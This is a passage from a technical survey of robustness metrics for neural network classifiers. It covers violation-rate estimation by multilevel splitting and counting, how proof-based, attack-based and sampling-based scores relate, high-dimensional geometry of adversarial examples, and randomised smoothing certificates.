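For the tent with $c=0.9999$, violations are the points with $|x|>0.9999$, so $p$ is 0.0001. The top tenth of the first draws have $|x|$ above about 0.9. After these points have spread out over the two end strips, the top tenth of them have $|x|$ above 0.99. Two more rounds raise the threshold to 0.999 and then to 0.9999, where the violations begin. Each of the four rounds keeps a share of 0.1, and the product of these shares is 0.0001, which equals $p$.

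The random steps take a lot of computation, because each requires a run of the network. With $N=10{,}000$ and $M=1{,}000$, the main settings in the paper, every level takes about ten million runs. At $p=0.0001$, plain sampling would need far fewer runs, since a million draws already give an error of about 10%. But at $p=10^{-12}$, splitting needs around twelve levels, or 120 million runs, while plain sampling needs $10^{14}$.

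If a ball has no violations, the level rises slowly but never reaches 0. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, $P_{\min}$, and report a rate of zero. A positive estimate always comes with actual violations, so it also proves that violations exist, whereas a reported zero is only statistical evidence that there are none.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for verifiers to check, and they had already shown that 172 of its 500 properties have violations and 328 do not. The method classified all 500 correctly, in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and, even with ten billion draws for each, found no violations for eight of the 172 properties that have them. By the rule of three, the violation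 rates for these eight are probably below $3\times10^{-10}$.

No verified answers were available for comparison on larger networks, including a CIFAR-100 classifier with about two million parameters. The splitting estimates agreed with plain sampling at radii where violations were common enough to count. At smaller radii, only splitting could give an estimate. Those estimates settled down as $M$ increased, which is encouraging but does not independently confirm them. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images, and estimates on them needed more random steps for similar accuracy.

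In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked the violation rates of an MNIST network during training with a method by Wong and Kolter that makes robustness easier to prove. The training radius rose to 0.1, and they estimated the rates for 50 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1, most of the rates were already negligible before this training began. At 0.2 they fell during training, but at 0.3 they began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. CAcc can't measure such changes when the rates are tiny, because rates of $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-80}$ both give a score of 100%.

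"Negligible" here meant below $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. A rate this low doesn't rule out violations. At a radius of 0.1, each pixel can take at least 26 of its 256 brightness levels, so the ball around a 784-pixel picture contains at least $26^{784}$ pictures, or about $10^{1109}$. If a share of $10^{-109}$ of them violated the property, there would still be about $10^{1000}$ violating pictures.

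Splitting uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients, which stop PGD, do not stop it. But it depends on high values of $s$ leading towards the violations. If the only violations form a narrow spike in a region where $s$ is otherwise low, the surviving points will probably gather elsewhere and the method will estimate the violation frequency as zero.

### Measuring the violating volume

For a network with few inputs, one can measure the violating part of the region instead of sampling it. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) do this in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* with an ordinary complete verifier. The verifier checks whether the region contains a violation and, if so, whether it also contains a point that meets the condition. The violation rate is 0% if the region contains no violations and 100% if it contains only violations. If it contains both kinds of point, they cut it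 in half and repeat the procedure on each half. The exact rate is the share of the original region covered by the pieces that contain only violations.

For the tent with $c=0.9$, the two halves are mirror images, so it's enough to follow the one from 0 to 1. Repeated halving shows no violations up to 0.875, only violations from 0.9375 to 1, and a mixed piece in between. A mixed piece will always remain on a continuous interval, because halving never cuts at exactly 0.9. Marzari and colleagues avoid this problem by counting points on a finite grid. In their worked example, two inputs that each range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 give 10,201 points, of which 8,951 are violations, a rate of 87.7%.

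They prove that this counting problem is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. The proof uses the translation from 3-SAT formulas to networks. Each satisfying assignment of the formula corresponds to exactly one violation, so a fast method for counting violations would also count satisfying assignments quickly.

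Exact counting is slow even for very small networks. It took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and it did not finish within 24 hours for similar networks with five inputs.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples some violations, cuts the region at their median along one input, and keeps one of the two sides at random. After $s$ cuts, the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. Each violation has a $2^{-s}$ chance of staying in the piece, so multiplying the count by $2^s$ gives the right total on average, wherever the cuts are placed. A single estimate can still be far too high. To get a lower bound, the method multiplies each estimate by $2^{-\beta}$, repeats the process $t$ times and keeps the lowest result. By Markov's inequality, each reduced estimate exceeds the true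 count with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The lowest exceeds it only if all $t$ do, which happens with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. Running the method on the opposite property gives an upper bound.

With $\beta=0.02$ and $t=350$, each bound fails with probability at most $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%. The table shows some of the results:

| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Time | Interval from CountingProVe | Time |
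|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| Random network | 5 | unfinished | 24 h | 48.59–52.22% | 124 min |
| Random network | 10 | unfinished | 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | unfinished | 24 h | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

The last row concerns the property for a distant, slow intruder. The property fails for 34 of the 45 networks in the family. For the network in this row, between one in 43 and one in 19 of the situations in the box are violations. A verifier's answer of "violated" would not give this frequency.

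However, plain sampling would have given similar intervals much faster. About 5,000 uniform draws are enough for an interval as narrow as the one in the second row at 99% confidence, and about 1,200 are enough for the last row. Networks of this size can process that many inputs in less than a second. CountingProVe's guarantee is also only probabilistic, so its extra hours of computation add very little when violations are this common.

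A bound that holds with certainty is worth more effort. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes such bounds without needing an exact count. The method splits the region into boxes and uses bound propagation to sort them into boxes with no violations, boxes with only violations, and undecided boxes. The total probability of the boxes with only violations is a lower bound on $p$, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. After the cuts described above, the tent's violation rate must lie between 6.25% and 12.5%. If the question is whether the rate is below 20%, the computation can stop there.

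The inputs can follow any distribution for which the probability of each box can be computed, not just a uniform one. The method can also compare probabilities, as in a fairness rule that requires a network screening job applicants to accept a disadvantaged group at a rate at least 80% of that for an advantaged group.

The method of Boetius and colleagues took 21 seconds on average on a set of robustness problems for ACAS Xu, while an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes. The problem that Boetius and colleagues solve includes the uniform counting problem as a special case, so it is at least as hard in the worst case. The main obstacle is the number of inputs, because the method splits the input space. Cutting every pixel range of an MNIST image once would create $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$. Guaranteed bounds of this kind are therefore realistic for controllers and forms with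 few fields, while images still require sampling.

### Tolerating a small violation rate

If the violation rate can be measured, one can also require it to be small instead of zero. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call this probabilistic robustness and train networks to withstand most perturbations rather than all of them. One way to turn the idea into a score is to choose a tolerance $\tau$ and count the test inputs whose violation rate does not exceed it:

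$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{X}}\mathbb{I}_{p(\hat{x})\le\tau}$$

This score can separate networks with the same CAcc. Suppose network A has a violation rate of 1% around every image, while network B has 100% around one image in a hundred and 0% around the others. Both have a CAcc of 99%. With $\tau=0.5\%$, A scores 0% and B scores 99%, but with $\tau=2\%$, A scores 100% and B still scores 99%. Which network is better therefore depends on how much risk is acceptable.

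Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training is too conservative, because it sacrifices ordinary accuracy to resist perturbations that hardly ever occur. Their method trains on random perturbations and minimises the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst share of them. With 20 draws and a share of 10%, for example, the network learns from the two draws with the highest loss. This takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the paper, also claims that in the high-dimensional settings it analyses, probabilistic robustness requires no loss of accuracy compared with the best possible classifier. It further claims that probabilistic robustness requires no more training examples than ordinary learning, whereas adversarial learning can require arbitrarily many.

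A later benchmark was less favourable to methods designed for random perturbations. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven image datasets. It measured the probability that a randomly perturbed image keeps its correct label, which is $1-p$ for true-label CR, and also ran four attacks. In most cases, adversarial training beat the methods designed for random perturbations on both measures, with little or no extra computation. Presumably, moving the class boundary away from the worst perturbation also moves it away from many ordinary ones.

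The methods designed for random perturbations kept higher accuracy on unperturbed images and generalized better from training images to new ones. So Robey and colleagues seem right that worst-case training has drawbacks, but it does not follow that their alternative gives the lowest violation rate. Zhang and colleagues also tested a hybrid, which uses PGD to look for the violation surrounded by the largest region of other violations and trains the network on it. The hybrid combined the advantages of both approaches but took longer to train.

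### Whether a high score is deceptive

Casadio and colleagues, who defined CAcc, found scores of 100% for SR and above 98% for SCR. They called such scores "deceivingly high" and left the experiments out of their detailed discussion. They write that random sampling misses the trickier violations when there are many dimensions. In their 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues call CAcc "the least reliable metric" of the three for the same reason.

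Casadio and colleagues introduced CAcc to estimate how often a random user meets a violation, whereas this criticism treats it as a weak way of searching for violations. Missing a violation that almost nobody meets is not an error in such an estimate. Random sampling is very reliable for this purpose because it is right on average, and its margin of error is easy to calculate and does not depend on the strength of an attack or a verifier's time limit.

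With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the MNIST networks that Flinkow and colleagues trained on labels alone had an average CAcc of 94.0% for CR, but their CSat was 0% because Marabou found a violation in every ball it checked. Both results can be correct, as they were for the tent with $c=0.9$. Even with one draw for each of MNIST's 10,000 test images, a measured CAcc of 94% would have a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. The noise doesn't account for all of the missing 6%, since these networks misclassified 2.4% of the unperturbed images.

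A low violation rate is also useful to know. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train a network that is never wrong, or to prove it if they did, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. It can compare a violation rate with an acceptable level of risk, but it can't do the same with a CSat of 0%.

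The critics are right that a CAcc of 100% should not be taken as evidence that no violation exists or that an attacker would not find one. Webb and colleagues concede that where there is a capable attacker, the distance to the nearest violation may matter more than how common violations are. Even for estimating how common violations are, a score of 100% is hard to use unless the number of draws is reported with it.

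### Which inputs to draw

A harder problem for CAcc is that people don't send uniform noise. A uniform draw from an L∞ ball changes every pixel independently, so the result looks like faint static. Stronger light might brighten all 784 pixels of a grey picture by up to 0.1, which keeps the picture inside the ball of radius 0.1. But if every pixel can become either lighter or darker, the chance that a uniform draw moves them all in the same direction is $2^{-783}$, or about $10^{-236}$. CAcc therefore gives practically no weight to overall brightening, which is a very common change.

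Other common changes lie outside the ball. Wang and colleagues list blur, rain, snow, brightness changes, flipped images and transmission errors as typical corruptions of real pictures. Moving a black-and-white drawing sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, an L∞ distance of 1. Researchers usually test robustness to such corruptions on benchmark sets of altered images, separately from robustness to attacks.

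The definition of the violation rate can accommodate all of this if a distribution $D$ of realistic inputs replaces the uniform one:

$$p_D(\hat{x})=\Pr_{x\sim D(\cdot\mid\hat{x})}\left[P(x)\text{ fails}\right]$$

Webb and colleagues call $D$ the input model. Their method works for any $D$ that they can sample from and whose density they can compute up to a constant factor. The $3/n$ bound holds for any $D$ if the draws are independent.

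The choice of $D$ can greatly change the violation rate, even when the network and its violations stay the same. For the tent with $c=0.9$, the rate is 10% for uniform inputs, 1% if inputs near the centre are more common (density $1-|x|$), and 19% if inputs near the ends are more common (density $|x|$).

A more realistic $D$ may still be wrong, and its errors limit how small a violation rate anyone can credibly claim. Let $d$ be the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probability under $D$ and its real probability. The violation rate under $D$ can then differ from the real one by as much as $d$. If $d$ is 1%, a rate of one in a million under $D$ guarantees only that the real rate is no more than about 1%. Multilevel splitting can estimate a rate of $10^{-50}$ quite precisely for a given $D$, but no one knows the probabilities of real pictures to within anything close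 to $10^{-50}$. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for when the distribution of perturbations is unknown.

Using recorded inputs from actual use avoids the need to model the input distribution. A random sample of 3,000 recorded pictures without a violation bounds the violation rate at 0.1% for the period and users it came from. However, someone has to label those pictures, whereas a slightly perturbed test image can usually keep the original's label. The bound also stops applying when the inputs change, for example because of a new camera or the first snow. If some users are attackers, they will choose their inputs after seeing how the network responds, so past inputs are a poor guide to what they will send next.

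## How the three measures constrain one another

A proof, an attack and a random sample can give the same network very different scores. But if CSat, CSec and CAcc use the same inputs, balls and condition, their definitions rule out some combinations of scores. In networks with thousands of inputs, geometry also makes it common for an attack to quickly find violations that a random sample would almost never include.

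### The order that always holds

Each score is an average over inputs, so it's enough to compare what one input $\hat{x}$ adds to each. Call these contributions $s$ for CSat, $a$ for CSec and $c$ for CAcc. If the ball contains no violation, then $s=1$. The attack's point and all the random draws lie in that ball, so they meet the condition as well, and $a=c=1$. If the ball does contain a violation, then $s=0$, and neither $a$ nor $c$ can be lower than 0. In both cases $s\le a$ and $s\le c$, and averaging over the inputs gives

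$$\mathrm{CSat}\le\mathrm{CSec}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{CSat}\le\mathrm{CAcc}$$

The second inequality holds for every sample of draws, however small, because no draw from a clean ball can be a violation. If a published CAcc or CSec is lower than CSat, there is an error somewhere. For example, the attack may have left the ball, the scores may come from different test images, or the verifier may have given a false proof. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) describe CSec as "always an optimistic approximation of CSat".

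Either CSec or CAcc can be the higher score. The tent with $c=0.9$ has a CAcc of 90%, while its CSec is 100% if PGD starts at the centre and 0% if it starts at a random point. But a perfect attack finds a violation whenever one exists, so $a=s$ for every input, and CSec equals CSat and can't be higher than CAcc. Casadio and colleagues' conclusion that "there is no relationship" between the two scores is therefore slightly too strong.

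This gives a test of the attack that needs no extra computation. If CSec is higher than CAcc, at least one input must have $a>c$. Since $a$ is either 0 or 1, that input has $a=1$ and $c<1$, so a random draw found a violation that the attack missed. Having the attack also try the random draws fixes this, because CSec can then never exceed CAcc. CSec can be below CAcc even when the attack is weak, so passing the test doesn't show that the attack is strong.

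CSat and CAcc together also give the average violation rate in the balls that contain violations. Balls without violations contribute nothing to the overall rate, $1-\mathrm{CAcc}$, so the average over the rest is $(1-\mathrm{CAcc})/(1-\mathrm{CSat})$, if CAcc is exact. For example, a CSat of 34% and a CAcc of 99% give an average of $0.01/0.66$, or about 1.5%.

### From one violation to a positive rate

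Let $M(x)$ be the margin, and suppose that $x$ is a violation only if $M(x)<0$. If the network is continuous and $M$ is negative at some point $x_0$, then $M$ is also negative everywhere within some distance $r$ of $x_0$. Part of this neighbourhood lies inside the ball and has positive volume, even if $x_0$ is at a corner of the ball, so the violation rate $p$ is positive. For such a network, CSat is exactly the share of inputs with $p=0$, which is the tolerance score from the previous section at its strictest setting, $\tau=0$.

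This works only if a violation requires a strictly negative margin. On the tent with $c=1$, the margin is zero at the two ends of the interval. If a margin of zero counted as a violation, those two points would bring CSat down to 0%, but CAcc would stay at 100% because a random draw would hit them with probability zero.

How small can a positive rate be? Suppose the neighbourhood is an L∞ cube of radius $r$, with $r\le 2\varepsilon$. In each of the $m$ coordinates it covers at least a length $r$ of the available $2\varepsilon$, so

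$$p\ge\left(\frac{r}{2\varepsilon}\right)^m$$

For an MNIST image and $r=\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is $2^{-784}$, or about $10^{-236}$. The true rate may be far higher, but continuity alone guarantees only a rate too small to detect by sampling.

### A linear classifier with 784 inputs

For a linear classifier, both the worst case and the typical case can be calculated exactly or almost exactly. One example has two classes and the margin $M(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where each of the 784 weights is 1 or −1. A picture $\hat{x}$ has a margin of 10, and none of its pixels is within 0.1 of black or white, so every point in the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around it is a valid picture.

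A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $\sum w_i\delta_i$. Each term is at least −0.1, so the sum is at least $-784\times0.1=-78.4$. The perturbation $\delta_i=-0.1\,w_i$ reaches this minimum by darkening the pixels with weight 1 and lightening those with weight −1. It lowers the margin from 10 to −68.4.

PGD finds this perturbation in one step. The gradient of the loss $-M$ is $-w$ at every point, and a step of 0.1 along its sign is $-0.1\,w$. A much smaller step would also work, because the margin reaches zero when every pixel moves by $10/784=0.0128$, about three brightness levels out of 255.

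If we now draw $\delta$ at random, with each $\delta_i$ uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, each $\delta_i$ has variance $0.2^2/12=0.00333$, because a uniform variable on an interval of length $\ell$ has variance $\ell^2/12$. Multiplying by a weight of 1 or −1 doesn't change the variance. The 784 terms are independent, so their variances add up to 2.61, and the change in margin has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2.61}=1.62$.

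A violation needs a fall of more than 10, or 6.19 standard deviations. A sum of so many small independent terms is very nearly normal, and a normal variable falls that far below its mean with probability $3.1\times10^{-10}$, or about 3 in 10 billion. (So far out in the tail the normal approximation is not perfect, and the exact value is slightly lower.)

If every test image had a margin of 10, CSat and CSec would both be 0%, while CAcc would be 99.99999997%. A random search would need about three billion draws on average to find a violation that PGD finds with one gradient.

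When a network has many inputs, a violation can be easy to find by attack yet almost never occur at random. With $m$ inputs, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by $m\varepsilon$, because all the changes push the same way. Random changes mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only $\varepsilon\sqrt{m/3}$. The worst case is therefore $\sqrt{3m}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.7 for one input but 48 for 784. With 784 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any margin from 10 to just under 78.4 gives a violation that exists, takes one step to find and practically never happens by chance.

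### Random directions and the nearest boundary

The same square root appears with L2 distances and in networks that aren't linear. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares $r^*$, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the class changes, with the distance to a class change in a random direction. If the boundary is flat, only the part of a step perpendicular to the boundary changes the input's distance from it. A direction of length 1 has $m$ components whose squares add up to 1, so the perpendicular component typically has size $1/\sqrt{m}$. Crossing the boundary in a random direction, forwards or backwards, therefore takes a distance of about $\sqrt{m}\,r^*$. For a large photograph classifier tested in the paper, $\sqrt{m}$ is about 400. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi,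 2018) derives the same scaling for uniform noise in balls like those used for CAcc, provided that the linear classifier's weights are random.

Fawzi and colleagues also study an attacker somewhere between a random user and PGD, who can choose the worst perturbation but only within $k$ dimensions selected at random. The distance needed is then about $\sqrt{m/k}\,r^*$. An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as large as an attacker with full control needs, and it may still be too small to see. In one demonstration, they allowed only perturbations made of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network still misclassified the picture, which looked the same as the original.

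For curved boundaries, the theorem requires the boundary between each relevant pair of classes to be smooth and nearly flat. If the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions, balls with a radius of roughly 500 times $r^*$ must fit against the boundary on both sides. The boundary of a ReLU network has corners, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. But in tests on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the attacker controlled between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the measured distance was on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. Because curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues take this agreement as indirect evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat. As further support, they show two-dimensional slices in which the boundaries looked almost straight except where two of them met.

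### Predicting distance from the error rate under noise

If a boundary is flat, a measured frequency gives the distance to the nearest violation. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The noise in the direction of the boundary is then also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network makes an error when it exceeds the distance $\rho$. The error rate is $\mu=\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

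$$\rho=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a linear model for CIFAR-10 images with an error rate of 1% under noise with $\sigma=0.1$. The nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy image is $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}=5.54$ away, more than 20 times as far.

Ford and colleagues then measured both quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave an error rate of 1% and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to what the formula for linear models predicts. They conclude that a peculiar boundary isn't needed to explain adversarial examples, because networks that fail 1% of the time under heavy noise should have errors about this close. The adversarially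 trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted.

They also give a bound that doesn't assume a flat boundary. For any classifier with error rate $\mu$ under the noise, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that no region of a given probability is farther from typical noisy points than one with a flat boundary.

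The bound doesn't apply to the clean image. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ almost always has a length close to 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the classifier gets about 1% of noisy images wrong. A typical noisy image is then only 0.17 from an error, within the bound of 0.23, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. The error rate under noise therefore doesn't determine how close the nearest violation is to the clean image without some knowledge of the boundary's shape.

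MNIST provides an exception. Ford and colleagues tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small L∞ perturbations. Under noise with $\sigma=0.3$, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. With pepper noise on a random 20% of pixels, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%, respectively. The robust network seems to have learned to round pixels towards black or white, which removes small changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat. Training can therefore make violations within a small ball harder for an attacker to find while making errors under other noise more common.

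Ford and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing new defences on noisy images. Several published ImageNet defences had seemed strong only because they masked gradients, and none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A lack of improvement is a useful warning sign because the test needs no attack, but the MNIST network shows that the test can't be conclusive.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found a clearer difference between ordinary test errors and adversarial errors on an artificial image task with known correct answers. The test errors lay mostly near the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images difficult, while the adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. But training with Gaussian noise removed about 90% of the adversarial errors, and the rest lay mostly near the true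 boundary. That fits Ford and colleagues' account fairly well, because it concerns errors under noise rather than on clean test images.

### Concentric spheres

For one artificial dataset, a similar bound applies to clean inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell whether a 500-dimensional point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 1.3. The correct answer is always known, and an attack that keeps the point on its sphere can't change it.

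One ReLU network made no errors on 20 million random points, so by the rule of three its error rate is probably below 1.5 in 10 million. PGD still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, 10,000 random points on that sphere were all at least 1.25 apart. A simpler network also had errors, at an estimated rate of about $10^{-20}$, which is far too low to detect by sampling. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the simpler network on an unlimited supply of fresh points, it reached a solution with no errors.

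"Adversarial Spheres" proves that for any classifier that gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of coordinates. With 500 coordinates, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only roughly doubles the limit. The networks trained in the paper came close to it.

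The result depends heavily on the data, because points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, unlike real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. So MNIST's geometry doesn't force errors to be nearly as close as they are, and networks could become more robust without becoming more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain adversarial examples by itself.

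### Randomised smoothing

All these links from frequency to distance depend on the shape of the boundary or the data. Randomised smoothing avoids this dependence by changing the classifier. It turns any base network $\hat{f}$ into a new classifier $g$, where $g(x)$ is the class that $\hat{f}$ gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to $x$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a frequency measured at $x$ guarantees a radius around $x$ in which $g$ has no violation.

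Suppose that $\hat{f}$ gives class A with probability at least $p_A$ under the noise, and that $p_A$ is above one half. Now an attacker shifts the input by $\delta$. Let $S$ be the set of points that $\hat{f}$ assigns to class A. Nothing else is known about $S$, so the proof looks for the set whose probability falls most. At a point $z$, the noise density after the shift divided by the density before it is

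$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio grows as $z$ moves in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $S$ therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios, since swapping some of them for equally probable points with higher ratios would make $S$ more probable after the shift. This argument is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The points with the lowest ratios form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$.

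The noise along $\delta$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, so a half-space of probability $p_A$ has its edge at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The shift moves the centre of the noise closer to the edge by $\|\delta\|$, and the probability of class A falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Class A certainly remains the most common answer while this is above one half, which means while the expression in the brackets is positive. Hence $g$ gives class A at every point within the L2 radius

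$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a probability $p_A$ of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16. No proof can give a larger radius from $p_A$ alone, because the base network might be the worst-case half-space.

The formula is the same as the one for linear models, with $p_A=1-\mu$, but it is a guarantee for $g$, whereas it was only an estimate for an ordinary network. For the linear classifier with 784 inputs, the L2 distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the length of $w$, or $10/28=0.357$. With $\sigma=0.25$, noise gives the margin a standard deviation of $0.25\times28=7$, so $p_A=\Phi(10/7)=92.3\%$ and the radius is $0.25\times10/7=0.357$, the same as the distance. Smoothing leaves a linear classifier with two classes unchanged, so here the frequency also gives the exact distance for the original classifier. The L∞ ball of radius 0.1 can contain violations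 because its corners are at an L2 distance of 2.8, far outside this radius.

### What the guarantee covers

For a real network, $p_A$ has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common class, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on its probability. The bound is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. If the bound isn't above one half, the procedure gives no guarantee for that image. With 10,000 certified images, up to ten could have a false guarantee on average.

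The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies give the same class, the lower bound is only $0.001^{1/n}$, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With 100,000 copies the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$, and reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million. Multilevel splitting can estimate much smaller error rates, but Cohen and colleagues decided against it because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee on its error.

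They tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the certified accuracy of $g$ under L2, again a lower estimate of CSat for true-label CR, with the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Correct without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

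Larger radii need more noise, and more noise hides more of the picture. A radius of 1.0 is also quite small for a photograph with about 150,000 values. It allows a change of 25 brightness levels in 100 of the values, or 8 levels in 1,000 of them. But at the time, no other method could certify ImageNet classifiers. Smoothing also works with a network of any size or design because it only needs the network's predictions.

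The guarantee applies to $g$, not to the base network $\hat{f}$. The base network may have a violation right next to $x$, or even misclassify $x$, as long as it usually gives the right class under noise. Anyone who certifies $g$ but deploys $\hat{f}$ has no guarantee. The base network also needs training on noisy pictures, because it would otherwise classify them poorly.

A user can only approximate $g$, because computing it exactly would take infinitely many noisy copies. In practice, a program takes a vote among perhaps 100 copies and abstains if the result is too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the class that $g$ gives, but may be able to push the vote close to a tie, so that the program often abstains.

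The guarantee covers an L2 ball because the noise is Gaussian, and other noise gives guarantees against other changes. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the argument for any pair of noise distributions, one before the attacker's change and one after, and applies it to an attacker who changes the training labels but not the input.

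## The three scores measured on the same networks

The scores can differ because violations are too rare for random draws to hit, because an attack misses them, or because a verifier runs out of time. In a 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues measured all three scores on the same small networks and attacked most of these networks with two losses, which makes it possible to separate the causes. A 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues gives CAcc and CSec for an MNIST classifier and a drone controller.

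### From a formula to a loss

Both papers train networks with differentiable logics, which translate a formula such as "the true class outscores every other class" into a loss. Training lowers this loss together with the usual loss for wrong labels. The 2026 paper compares quantitative linear logic (QLL), which it proposes, with DL2, with a version of signal temporal logic (STL), and with four fuzzy logics, in which truth is a number from 0 to 1. In every case, APGD searches each ball for the point with the highest loss, and training lowers the loss at that point.

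The logics differ most once the condition holds. Suppose the true class $y$ scores 5 and its two rivals score 3 and 1. DL2 assigns each rival a penalty of $\max(z_i-z_y,0)$, where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, so both penalties are 0. Gödel logic, one of the fuzzy logics, gives both comparisons the highest truth value, 1. If the stronger rival's score rises from 3 to 4, neither logic's loss changes. Both gradients are zero, so an attack has no direction to follow.

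QLL instead uses

$$\frac{1}{p}\log\sum_i e^{p(z_i-z_y)}$$

where the sum includes the true class and a larger $p$ makes the result follow the strongest rival more closely. With $p=1$, the loss in the example rises from 0.14 to 0.33, so the attack can tell that it is getting closer to a violation.

With $p=1$ this formula is exactly cross-entropy. With $p=5$ it is the cross-entropy computed on scores multiplied by five, then divided by five. For CR, training with QLL is therefore very close to the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017, so its good results are less surprising than they might seem for a new logic.

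### Classification robustness on MNIST

Flinkow and colleagues used networks with two small convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, because larger networks would have taken too long to verify. They trained each kind of network five times with different random seeds. For MNIST, APGD ran for 20 steps with two restarts. Marabou checked a fixed random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per instance. The published averages are consistent with a subset of 100 images. Verification for the whole study still took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

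The table gives average scores for true-label CR at $\varepsilon=0.2$:

| Trained with | CAcc | CSec, own loss | CSec, QLL loss | CSat, proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel logic | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| DL2 | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| STL | 85.0% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
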